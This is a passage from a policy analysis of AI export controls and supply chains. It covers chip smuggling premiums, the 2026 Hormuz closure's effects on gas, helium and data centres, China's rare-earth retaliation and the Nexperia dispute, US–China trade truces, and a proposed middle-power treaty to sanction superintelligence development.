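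A gap in months is also an unreliable measure of a gap in ability. If AI progress speeds up, a country can stay seven months behind while its models fall further behind in what they can do. An index also compares only the best model from each country, not how many people can use it. A developer short of chips may still release one excellent model but then have to limit its customers or raise its prices, and a shortage would lead to these changes before it lowered test scores.

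Prices provide some evidence of the controls' effect without requiring a guess about how China would have done otherwise. The Financial Times found in 2025 that smuggled servers with eight B200s sold in China for about 50 per cent more than in the United States. At that premium, a given budget buys only two-thirds as many chips. Buyers would not pay it if they could easily get what they needed from Huawei, from legal imports or by renting, so the controls had made good chips scarcer in China. But a company that can afford the premium can still build a competitive model, especially when it can learn from a stronger one.

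## Energy: what the 2026 Hormuz closure showed

A government could try to restrain AI by withholding energy instead of chips. Nobody has imposed an energy embargo for that purpose, but the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz came close to testing one. From the end of February, the war with Iran cut off almost 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and about a third of its helium, which chipmakers need. Gas prices rose sharply in Asia and Europe, yet chip factories kept running and the AI industry kept growing.

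An outsider could raise the price of energy, cut off fuel deliveries, or withhold equipment such as transformers and turbines. The closure mainly tested the effect of higher prices. Iran blocked a share of the world's supply and buyers could still compete for the rest, whereas an embargo on one country is meant to stop it from buying at any price.

### The April forecast

Six weeks into the war, Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) predicted that even many more months of closure would not greatly harm AI. It rated the risk to each part of the industry separately.

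| Part of the industry | Possible cause of disruption | Risk | Importance to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy and helium shortages | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the United States | Energy prices | Low | High |
| Data centres elsewhere in Asia and in Europe | Energy prices | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf states | Attacks and political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
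| Investment from the Gulf states | Lost oil and gas income | High | Medium to high |

The forecaster disclaimed expertise in war and energy and warned that a much wider conflict could prove the forecast wrong. The closure lasted long enough to test the forecast. Shipping partly recovered around the June agreement, but traffic through the strait was still badly disrupted in late November.

### Gas became expensive, except in America

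Liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled into a liquid for shipping, matters more to AI than oil does because few countries generate much of their electricity from oil. According to the International Energy Agency's *Gas Market Report, Q3-2026* (2026), LNG shipments from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates fell by 35 billion cubic metres between March and June compared with a year earlier. Producers elsewhere added about 27 billion, mostly from new plants in North America and Africa, so world production fell by only 4 per cent in those months.

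By November the agency estimated that other producers had made up about two-thirds of the loss since March, down from three-quarters in June. It expected global LNG output for the whole year to fall by 3 per cent, the largest annual drop on record (金融界's *IEA预计伊朗战争将致全球LNG产量创有记录以来最大年度降幅* (2026)). Reopening the strait would not restore all of the lost supply. Iranian strikes damaged two production lines at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex with a combined capacity of 12.8 million tonnes a year, according to Offshore Technology's *The 2026 gas shock delays LNG glut* (2026). That is about a sixth of Qatar's pre-war capacity.

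Prices peaked in March and then eased, but stayed well above 2025 levels. The American figure below comes from 虎嗅网's *美以伊战争冲击全球天然气市场* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same IEA report.

| Market | Average price, April to June 2026 (dollars per million British thermal units) | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 17.50 | +45% |
| Europe | almost 16 | +32% |
| United States | 2.95 | −7.5% |

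American gas became cheaper during the worst disruption the LNG trade has ever had. The United States produces more gas than it uses, but its export terminals were already full before the war, so foreign buyers could not bid much more gas away from American users. Most AI data centres are in the United States, so most of the industry never faced the higher prices abroad.

### What a price rise costs a chipmaker

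TSMC does face higher energy prices, because Taiwan imports its gas by sea. The company used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 per cent of Taiwan's total. At the average industrial price, roughly 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to:

25 billion kWh × $0.12 ≈ $3 billion

Epoch AI estimated the bill at under 3 per cent of TSMC's revenue that year. Revenue was about $90 billion, which makes the bill slightly over 3 per cent, but the difference does not affect the argument.

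The share has probably fallen since then, because TSMC's sales have grown so fast. Nordqvist (2026), in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, reports revenue of $46.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Suppose that TSMC now uses 40 per cent more electricity than in 2024 and pays the same price. Its bill for the quarter would be:

25 billion kWh × 1.4 ÷ 4 × $0.12 ≈ $1.05 billion, or 2.2 per cent of revenue

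By early April, gas in Asia and Europe cost about 70 per cent more than before the war. If TSMC's electricity price had risen as much, it would have paid an extra $0.74 billion, or 1.6 per cent of revenue. Its operating margin in that quarter was 58.7 per cent, according to the Thai news service RYT9 (2026), so electricity would have to cost about 27 times as much to eliminate its operating profit. The 70 per cent figure probably overstates the rise in TSMC's electricity price, since gas generates only part of Taiwan's power.

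TSMC's managers warned in April that higher prices for gases and chemicals might reduce profits, according to *TSMC, SMIC, and other semiconductor manufacturers respond* (2026). Six months later, the company reported its highest quarterly profit ever. Its gross margin slipped from the previous quarter, but Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes this to larger shipments of its newest, 2-nanometre chips. The April forecast was right about chip factories.

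### What it costs a data centre

Data centres use far more electricity than the factories that make their chips, so energy is a larger share of their costs. An Nvidia H100 used about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, including the cooling and other equipment around it, and its owner could rent it out for about $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year after allowing for idle time. If electricity became 70 per cent dearer, the owner would lose:

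$1,000 × 0.7 ÷ $15,000 ≈ 4.7 per cent of revenue

The newer B300 draws up to twice as much power as an H100, so it uses about $2,000 of electricity a year. It also has two and a half times the H100's peak speed, which makes it worth more than twice the rent. Rents vary a good deal with the length of the contract and the state of the market, but at $4 an hour and with the same idle time, a B300 would earn $30,000:

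$2,000 × 0.7 ÷ $30,000 ≈ 4.7 per cent

At a rent of $5 an hour, the loss would be 3.7 per cent. In Taiwan, where industrial electricity costs about 50 per cent more than in the United States, the loss would be about 7 per cent at the lower rent. Newer chips have not made AI much more sensitive to the price of power, because their owners earn more from each kilowatt-hour.

On these figures, electricity prices would have to rise fifteenfold before a company that already owns its chips would lose money by running them, because only then would the electricity cost more than the rent the chips bring in. Planned data centres are more vulnerable. Epoch AI thought that an energy crisis might raise the total cost of some projects in Europe and Asia by 10 to 20 per cent, which could be enough to stop them, especially at smaller cloud companies with weak finances. It added that Nvidia could respond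 by cutting its prices, and that developers might build in the United States instead.

That part of the forecast is harder to check, because a developer who drops a project rarely gives a single reason. The totals show no sign of a slowdown, though. The world's stock of AI compute grew by about a third between January and May, and in October TSMC forecast that its sales would rise again, to more than $52 billion in the fourth quarter. Some European and Asian projects may have been lost without reducing the number of chips the industry bought.

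### Helium

Losing helium looked more dangerous than losing gas because helium has no good substitute. Chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers during production. It is mainly a by-product of natural gas, so when Qatar's gas plants stopped, its helium production stopped too.

The main chipmaking countries depended heavily on Qatar for rare gases such as helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 per cent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. South Korea bought 64.7 per cent of its helium there. Helium is hard to stockpile because it is shipped as an extremely cold liquid that gradually warms and escapes, so sellers usually have to deliver it within 45 days. *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking* (Tom's Hardware) cites an estimate that chipmakers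 can store about six weeks' supply, and reports that some 200 of the special containers used to ship helium were stuck near the strait.

The factories were still open after six weeks. Petroni and Orru reported in June, in *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, that spot prices had more than doubled but no large chipmaker had suffered a significant disruption. They explain that chipmakers had long-term contracts with several suppliers, and that gas companies could draw on underground caverns that hold more helium than the chip industry uses in a year. The main reason they give is that chipmakers earn enough to outbid nearly everyone else. The industry uses about a quarter of the world's helium, so even with a third of the supply gone, the rest was well over twice what it needed.

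Factories can also reuse the gas. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 per cent of its helium, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update*. A factory that recovers 85 per cent needs to buy only 15 units for every 100 it uses, so its stocks last much longer and it spends much less on helium. Samsung and SK Hynix signed new long-term contracts, mostly for American helium, and accepted higher prices, according to the market research firm TrendForce.

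Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reported in November that a supplier to Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota chipmaker, had limited its helium deliveries, although a chemist it interviewed had not heard of any plant closing. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* considered chipmakers more likely to gradually shift scarce capacity to their most profitable products than to shut down. Since AI chips are among the most profitable, makers of cars and household appliances would run short of chips first.

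Several governments reacted by protecting their own supplies. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China banned them temporarily on 10 July (Hsiao 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). In October the United States added helium to its list of critical materials, which makes more federal finance available to producers (St. John 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). The United States had already become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan by July (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

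The closure thus gave Washington more control over helium, which its allies' chip factories can't do without. That control would be less useful against China. The United States, Canada and Qatar produced 79 per cent of the world's helium in 2025, but the remaining 21 per cent is nearly as much as the world's chip industry uses. China could probably supply its own chipmakers from Russian and domestic production if it recycled more helium and gave them priority over other users.

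### Strikes on Gulf data centres

In the war's first weeks, Iranian drones and missiles also hit Oracle and Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the Gulf, and AWS customers lost service. These were ordinary cloud facilities, not AI centres. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a site under construction for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates. The site is planned to have more than 1 gigawatt of capacity at first and eventually 5.

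A data centre of that size is impossible to hide and hard to defend against every drone. Epoch AI expected the fear of future attacks to do more harm than the attacks themselves, since investors must consider the whole life of a building that costs billions. That fear was well founded at the end of the year, when tankers were still exploding in the strait and the US government had given up on an agreement.

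Losing Gulf sites would not slow frontier AI much. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever have hosted more than about 10 per cent of the world's AI data centres. Electricity costs more in the Emirates than in the United States, the heat makes cooling harder, and there are few local specialists. Chips meant for Abu Dhabi can go to Texas instead, if a site there has power.

Gulf money is harder to replace. Governments and funds in the region have reportedly promised to invest a total of up to $300 billion in AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a leaked memo that the Middle East could easily provide $100 billion or more. Some companies planned data centres in the Gulf partly to win over these investors. The closure cut the oil income behind these promises, because pipelines that bypass the strait carried only about 5 million barrels a day, compared with the 20 million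 that used to pass through it.

Epoch AI put the flow of Gulf money into AI at tens of billions of dollars a year, while the industry was spending close to $1 trillion. Losing $50 billion a year would cut that spending by about 5 per cent. Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold more than $5 trillion, so they could sell other assets to keep investing. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates said in March that they would not change their plans. Companies that depend on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were most at risk, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta can pay for most of their chips out of their own profits.

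### Why everyone else runs short first

In a shortage, fuel goes to whoever can pay most, unless a government steps in. AI companies can pay more than almost anyone. The table compares what a 70 per cent rise in energy prices would do to AI and to a maker of ammonia, the basis of nitrogen fertiliser. Natural gas is typically about three-quarters of the cost of producing ammonia.

| Business | Energy's share | Effect of a 70% rise |
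|---|---|---|
| Ammonia plant | about 75% of costs | Costs rise by about 53% |
| Owner of a rented B300 | about 7% of revenue | Loses about 5% of revenue |
| TSMC | about 2% of revenue | Loses about 1.6% of revenue |

The IEA reports that high gas prices in 2026 reduced nitrogen fertiliser production in Asia and Europe, while the war stopped most exports from the Gulf. In July the agency expected India to use 8 per cent less gas over the year, mainly because industry could not afford it. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026) reports that by 19 November the IEA was warning of higher costs for consumers and, in some cases, shortages.

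To stop AI by raising energy prices, a coalition would therefore have to raise them about fifteenfold, and farmers, factories and poor households would be in serious trouble long before prices rose that far. The coalition could not easily exempt these groups. The sanctions on Iran's oil sales had exceptions for food and medicine, but a power station supplies hospitals and data centres through the same grid, and only the target's own government can decide which to disconnect.

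That government might cut off data centres before homes, because doing so is less unpopular. Taiwan already keeps household electricity cheap at the expense of industrial users. But a government that considers AI vital to its security would probably supply AI first, as Iran did with its centrifuges and the Soviet Union with its military computers. Taiwan and South Korea have a simpler reason to keep chip factories running, since they depend on the income from chip exports.

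### Who could run out of fuel

Unlike a price rise, a complete cut in fuel would leave buyers unable to get gas at any price. The countries most important to AI differ greatly in how exposed they are.

| Country | Share of electricity from gas | Source of the gas | Main role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 40% | Its own fields | Most data centres and leading models |
| China | 3% | Its own fields, pipelines and LNG | The leading rival to American AI |
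| Taiwan | 30–40% | Almost entirely LNG | Nearly all advanced AI chips |
| South Korea | 30–40% | LNG | Most high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | 30–40% | LNG | Chipmaking machines and materials |

The two countries with the strongest AI programmes, the United States and China, are the hardest to restrain by withholding fuel. Nobody outside the United States can cut off its gas. China imports a lot of fuel, but it generates most of its power from domestic coal and from hydro, wind, solar and nuclear energy. During the closure it helped to balance the market by producing more gas at home and using less, which cut its LNG imports by 12 per cent between March and June.

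Japan and South Korea had more trouble, but they had alternatives. Japan restarted nuclear reactors and burned more coal, and the IEA expected its gas use to fall by 5 per cent over the year. South Korea also switched some generation to coal.

Taiwan has fewer options. It closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025, and its LNG tanks hold only about 11 days' supply. Before the war, Qatar provided about a third of its LNG. In June the state oil company, CPC, hoped that Qatari cargoes would start arriving again in early September if the strait reopened (Liu 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). When the conflict spread to the Red Sea instead, the government brought forward its winter preparations, although domestic supplies remained stable (Chuang 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk*). A large exporting country, which Taiwan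 did not name, had also promised it gas.

Taiwan got through 2026 because it lost only one gas supplier and could turn to others. A blockade would cut off all of them at once. The gas tanks would be empty within two weeks, and Taiwan would lose up to 40 per cent of its power. The remaining power would still be more than seven times what TSMC used in 2024, so the government could in principle keep the factories going by rationing everyone else. But chipmaking needs a very steady current, and even a brief dip in voltage can ruin wafers. The remaining power stations also burn imported coal, which a blockade would stop too. Finished chips would also be unable to leave the island.

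Cutting off Taiwan's fuel is therefore the only energy measure that could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. It would also be an act of war against 23 million people, and existing data centres in America and China would keep running. China is the state best placed to do it, but its own developers still want chips from TSMC.

### Transformers, turbines and batteries

Withholding power equipment is a slower and more selective method. As with chips, a data centre keeps the transformers it has already bought and can go on running, but a new one can't open without them. An equipment embargo could therefore limit growth, and the United States is more exposed to one than to any fuel embargo. American developers were already waiting years for some equipment before the war.

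| Equipment | Typical wait in 2025 | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | Three to seven years | GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy (Germany), Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) |
| Large transformers | About two and a half years | Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy, GE Vernova, and the South Korean companies Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric |
| Grid batteries | Usually less than a year | CATL, BYD and other Chinese companies; Tesla, partly with Chinese cells |

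Gas turbines are the closest thing to a Western chokepoint. Three companies make most of the large ones, and China is still learning to build its own. The first heavy-duty turbine it designed itself entered service in 2023 and produces only 50 megawatts, a small fraction of what the largest Western models produce. But China has so much other generating capacity that it doesn't need gas turbines for AI. An embargo on them would inconvenience China less than American restrictions on pipeline equipment inconvenienced the Soviet Union in 1982.

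The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would make up about 80 per cent of the American supply of large transformers in 2025, and that total supply would still fall about 30 per cent short of demand. Only one American company makes the special steel for transformer cores. Most of the imports come from friendly countries such as Mexico and South Korea, which makes a deliberate embargo unlikely. It also means that several of America's allies could slow the construction of American data centres if they chose to.

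China's hold is strongest in batteries and materials. It makes more than three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and nearly all of the iron-phosphate type that power companies prefer for storage. In 2024 it supplied about 70 per cent of the lithium-ion batteries that the United States imported. Data centres use batteries for backup and to smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop a calculation together. American-made turbines also need a little yttrium for the heat-resistant coating on their blades, a metal that the United States does not mine in significant amounts and buys almost entirely from China.

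These dependencies give an outsider real power to cause delays, but AI companies can outbid other buyers here too. With cooling and other equipment, a 1-gigawatt data centre has room for about 360,000 B300s. At $30,000 a year each, they would bring in:

360,000 × $30,000 ÷ 12 ≈ $900 million a month

A gas power station of the same size costs between $2 billion and $3 billion, so a developer could pay double for it and recover the extra cost by opening about three months earlier. Some developers have therefore accepted expensive stopgaps. The owner of the Colossus data centre in Memphis, for example, brought in trailer-mounted gas turbines and large Tesla batteries instead of waiting for a full grid connection. An equipment embargo would make such substitutes scarcer too, but electricity companies and house builders would probably be the first to go without transformers, because they can't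 pay as much as AI companies.

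## China's retaliation and the use of chip controls as bargaining chips

China is much better able to retaliate against sanctions than Iran was before 2026, because it refines most of the world's rare earths and several other metals that foreign factories need. Iran had almost nothing to withhold except oil, which other producers replaced. In 2025 China began to restrict rare-earth exports, and twice that year the United States withdrew or suspended an export control of its own to get supplies moving again.

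### What China can withhold

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. They are fairly common in the ground, but separating them takes hundreds of chemical steps and leaves toxic waste. Most Western companies left the business to China. The IEA reports that in 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent. China also made 94 per cent of the strongest permanent magnets, up from about half in 2005.

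Those magnets drive compact electric motors, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps the magnets working at high temperatures. In a lithography machine, such motors position the wafer under the light. Data centres use the magnets in hard disks and cooling fans. Chipmakers also line their etching chambers with yttrium compounds that withstand the corrosive gas.

Gallium and germanium are mostly by-products of refining aluminium and zinc, so higher prices do not quickly increase supply. China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium and more than half of its germanium. Gallium is used in power converters and in lasers that carry data between servers. Germanium is used in optical fibre, and chipmakers use layers of silicon-germanium to build the newest transistors.

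The quantities are tiny. American companies use roughly 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year. The IEA found in 2026 that gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, but even at $1,500 a kilogram the whole American supply would cost only:

20,000 kg × $1,500 = $30 million

The AI industry could pay many times that, as chipmakers did for helium, but money is less useful when one country produces almost all of the supply and can refuse to sell.

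Replacing China as a supplier of rare earths would take years, although the technology is well known. A refinery takes several years to build, and a new mine often takes more than ten. Japan has been trying to reduce its dependence since 2010, when China cut off its rare earths during a territorial dispute. It financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and over more than a decade reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. China tightened its controls on Japan again in January 2026, and Japan's imports of dysprosium raw materials fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, according to a headline in Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026).

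Investors hesitate to back new rare earth producers because Chinese competitors can cut prices and bankrupt them. Global Trade Review's *Rare earths need financing overhaul as China threat looms* adds that few reliable market prices exist outside China on which to base a long-term contract. To get around these problems, the US Defense Department bought a stake in the owner of California's Mountain Pass mine in 2025 and signed a ten-year purchase agreement. Refining outside China is growing but still small, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), and global investment in critical minerals fell by 9 per cent in 2025.

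### The exchange of 2025

China had already retaliated against American chip controls in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory. American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico then rose sharply, which suggests that traders were rerouting Chinese metal through those countries, much as others reroute American chips to China.

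| Date | Measure | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | China suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| April 2025 | China requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them | Still in force |
| May 2025 | The United States restricts chip-design software | The United States withdrew the restriction in July 2025 |
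| September 2025 | The United States extends its Entity List to subsidiaries | The United States suspended the rule in November 2025 |
| October 2025 | China greatly expands its rare-earth controls | China suspended the expansion in November 2025 |

The April rules, a response to President Trump's tariffs, covered exports to every country, so buyers could not avoid them by buying through Thailand. Chinese officials could take 45 working days to review each application, and car factories ran short of magnets within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May. Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reported that the company said at the time it had brought forward a planned break. In June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, called the supply of magnets "hand-to-mouth" and said the company had been forced to shut factories, Fortune (2025) reported. Suzuki stopped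 making its Swift model in Japan, and AM Online reported that several European parts makers had closed plants or production lines.

The two governments agreed in Geneva in May to reduce tariffs, and Washington expected rare-earth shipments to recover. When China's export approvals remained slow, the United States restricted sales of chip-design software, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). It also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics. The software company Synopsys received the order on 29 May and a letter cancelling it on 2 July. The software restriction lasted about five weeks, too short to delay many chips, which typically take more than a year to design. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said later in July that resuming sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China was also part of the rare-earth negotiations.

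The calm lasted less than three months. On 29 September the United States extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it, so listed companies could no longer buy through subsidiaries. Ten days later China replied with six measures covering rare-earth technology, batteries, graphite and very hard industrial materials. One would have required a Chinese licence for magnets and certain other goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Beijing also planned to decide case by case whether to license materials for making chips at 14 nm or below and for AI research with possible military uses.

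The IEA estimated that these controls could put at risk $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China, according to Enlit World. That figure is the value of the goods that depend on the materials. Actual losses would have been smaller because factories hold some stocks and can find some substitutes. But Project Blue reported that exporters began holding back shipments before the rules took effect.

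Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its subsidiaries rule for the same period. China's April licensing system stayed in place, according to JD Supra's *China Suspends Export Controls on Certain Critical Minerals and Related Items*. China could therefore still slow shipments without announcing a new restriction.

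### Nexperia

The worst shortage that autumn involved simple chips that sell for a few cents. Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes such chips, which help control car windows and windscreen wipers. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the American rule of 29 September also covered Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act to take the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) cites "serious governance shortcomings" and the risk that Europe would lose important technology. No minister had used the 1952 law before, according to *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (Dutch News, 2025). An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng. The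 Dutch government denied acting under American pressure, but court papers showed that American officials had told the government in June that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to win an exemption.

The minister's order gave him little control over Nexperia's factories in China. About 70 per cent of the company's shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Transport Topics' *Global Carmakers Brace for Production Cuts on Chip Shortage* (2025) reported that Honda shut a car factory in Mexico and halved production in Canada when China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Work also stopped or slowed at three Bosch plants in Germany and Portugal, and Nissan made fewer cars in Japan, according to Chiang and Hsiao's *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh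 on global automakers*.

China allowed exports for civilian use again on 9 November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order ten days later. The shortage continued, partly because Nexperia's European managers had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. In December Honda announced further stoppages at two Japanese plants for the new year.

The Netherlands intervened to protect its supply of chips but temporarily lost most of it. Nexperia has since become two businesses in practice. The Chinese side has found other wafer suppliers, while the European side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Nexperia is suing Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*), and a Chinese court has frozen about $300 million of Nexperia's assets. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing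 the company. Wingtech says that the fines could reach €300 million and that the order has no legal effect in China (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*).

None of these reported stoppages was at an AI chip factory or a data centre. Shortages in the car industry, which employs far more people than AI companies do, seem to have been enough to get American technology controls lifted, so China did not have to hurt AI companies.

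### The truce at the end of 2026

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, but Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* found that the licensing system had barely changed. In 2025 the White House had said China would "effectively eliminate" its mineral controls, but it did not repeat that claim in its summary of the May meeting.

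The two governments had agreed on two six-month extensions, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. After a summit in September they settled for two months instead because of concerns about compliance. Trump and Xi met again in November but did not agree on a longer extension. EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026) reported Greer as saying that a further extension depended largely on whether the United States received rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". Like the 60-day licence for Iranian oil, a two-month extension is too short for a manufacturer to plan around.

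China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony has a separate timetable and remains suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that American military users still can't buy these metals.

The November 2026 American rule on rented computing tested the truce. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later, the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium ban anyway. Greer said the rule only closed loopholes, though he thought some retaliation would not be unusual. The truce evidently allows some new chip controls, but neither government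 has said how extensive they can be.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

China is also preparing to control exports of AI itself. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 technologies, some of which involve models, computing clusters and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying a listed model abroad but would not stop foreigners from using it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

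The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers and gives new open-source exports a simpler licensing process. The ministry said that companies could still export most AI technology freely and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

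These exemptions leave China with much less to withhold than it has in minerals. It can't take back the Qwen models that Yandex and others have already downloaded. It could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, but that would do more harm to countries that build on Chinese AI, such as Russia, than to the United States, which has stronger models of its own. The list may be more useful in negotiations, where Beijing could offer to relax it in return for changes to American rules.

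### Should Washington trade its controls away?

American officials used to say that technology controls were not negotiable. The case for negotiating starts with America's own weaknesses. Kilcrease advises governments to judge the whole balance of economic leverage between two countries instead of a single chokepoint. On that view, a new chip rule that provokes a magnet embargo may hurt the United States more than China. Suspending the rule gives the United States time to build refineries and magnet factories. The delay may favour the United States, because it needs to finance a known technology, while China will probably need most of the 2030s to replace ASML's best machines.

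The measures Washington gave up in 2025 were also recent. It had imposed the software restriction to put pressure on China, and the subsidiaries rule was only six weeks old. Washington kept its main controls on chipmaking machines.

Lutnick defended chip sales to China by saying they would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. In China, the word recalled the opium trade. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how angry officials told Chinese developers not to buy the H20, so the concession of allowing its sale lost much of its bargaining value.

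Security specialists and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that selling the H20 was "a strategic misstep". When the United States bargains with chip controls, it hands over computing power, and China also learns that retaliation works. In 2025 the United States lifted the software restriction and then suspended the subsidiaries rule, yet in November 2026 Greer was still asking for the same rare earths. China is now asking Europe for something similar, linking rare-earth licences to European export licences for Chinese companies. Chinese negotiators could fairly reply that Washington also kept adding restrictions after each agreement.

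If Washington relaxes its own controls in a trade deal, it will find it harder to justify asking the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales for the sake of security. Europeans made the same complaint about Reagan's pipeline sanctions in 1982. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that allies and suppliers struggle to plan when American policy changes abruptly, and that they should be careful about relying on technology they don't control. So far, the Netherlands and Japan have kept their controls on chipmaking machines. The damage to cooperation is more likely to appear when Washington asks for something new, such as the servicing ban in the MATCH Act.

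Bargaining can also weaken a control that is never formally negotiated. Trump suggested, for example, that the Commerce Department delayed action on Megaspeed to protect relations with China. If he was right, Chinese companies gained months of access to advanced chips, and the United States received no specific concession in return.

A government can avoid some of this bargaining by preparing before it imposes controls. At the price assumed earlier, five years of American gallium consumption, about 100 tonnes, would cost about $150 million, which is very little compared with the AI industry's spending. But that much gallium would be hard to find once China had stopped selling. American buyers could build a reserve during the current suspension if China grants the licences. Magnets are harder to stockpile because manufacturers need them in thousands of shapes and grades, so the United States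 would need its own magnet factories.

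## Proposals to sanction anyone who builds superintelligence

Governments have so far used chip controls to stay ahead of a rival or to win trade concessions. Some researchers want governments to use these controls to stop everyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They fear that its makers would lose control of it and humanity might not survive, or that whoever did control it could dominate every other country. No government has adopted such a plan, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make an American company withdraw its two strongest models.

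### A treaty among middle powers

One plan relies on middle powers, countries such as Germany, Japan and Canada that have large economies but little chance of winning an AI race. According to the plan, a middle power can side with the United States or China and hope that the winner respects its sovereignty (the "Vassal's Wager"), but it would have no say in whether the winner could control its own AI. The plan therefore calls for middle powers to act together to stop both superpowers.

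They think the matter is more urgent than nuclear weapons were, because two nuclear states can deter each other for decades. A country that automated every important step of AI research could improve its systems faster than anyone else, so its lead would keep growing. The treaty's red lines therefore concern AI research and development. Each marks a more dangerous stage of work outside an agreed inspection system, and each has a penalty attached:

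1. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to all non-members, and imports of AI services from them.
2. If a country crosses a red line, members tighten the export controls.
3. They then impose targeted sanctions.
4. If the work continues, they move to a broad trade embargo.
5. The last economic step is complete isolation.

In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and could claim a right of self-defence. A country could escape the penalties by accepting inspections, so the plan uses them both to deny it resources and to pressure it to comply.

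All members would escalate together, which would spread any retaliation across the whole group. They would fix the penalties in advance, so the target would know what to expect. The treaty would take effect only when its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population, so no member would have to provoke a superpower before then.

The countries with the most control over chip supply would not reach either threshold. On 2025 figures, the shares are roughly:

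| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany | 11% | 4% |
| The same five and India | 15% | 21% |
| The same six, Britain and Canada | 20% | 23% |

Without India, adding the rest of the European Union would satisfy the economic test but not the population test. The coalition would then need several countries the size of Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria, which have much less to withhold. The drafters expect that once the treaty is in force, membership will become more attractive as more countries join, until one superpower joins and leaves the other isolated.

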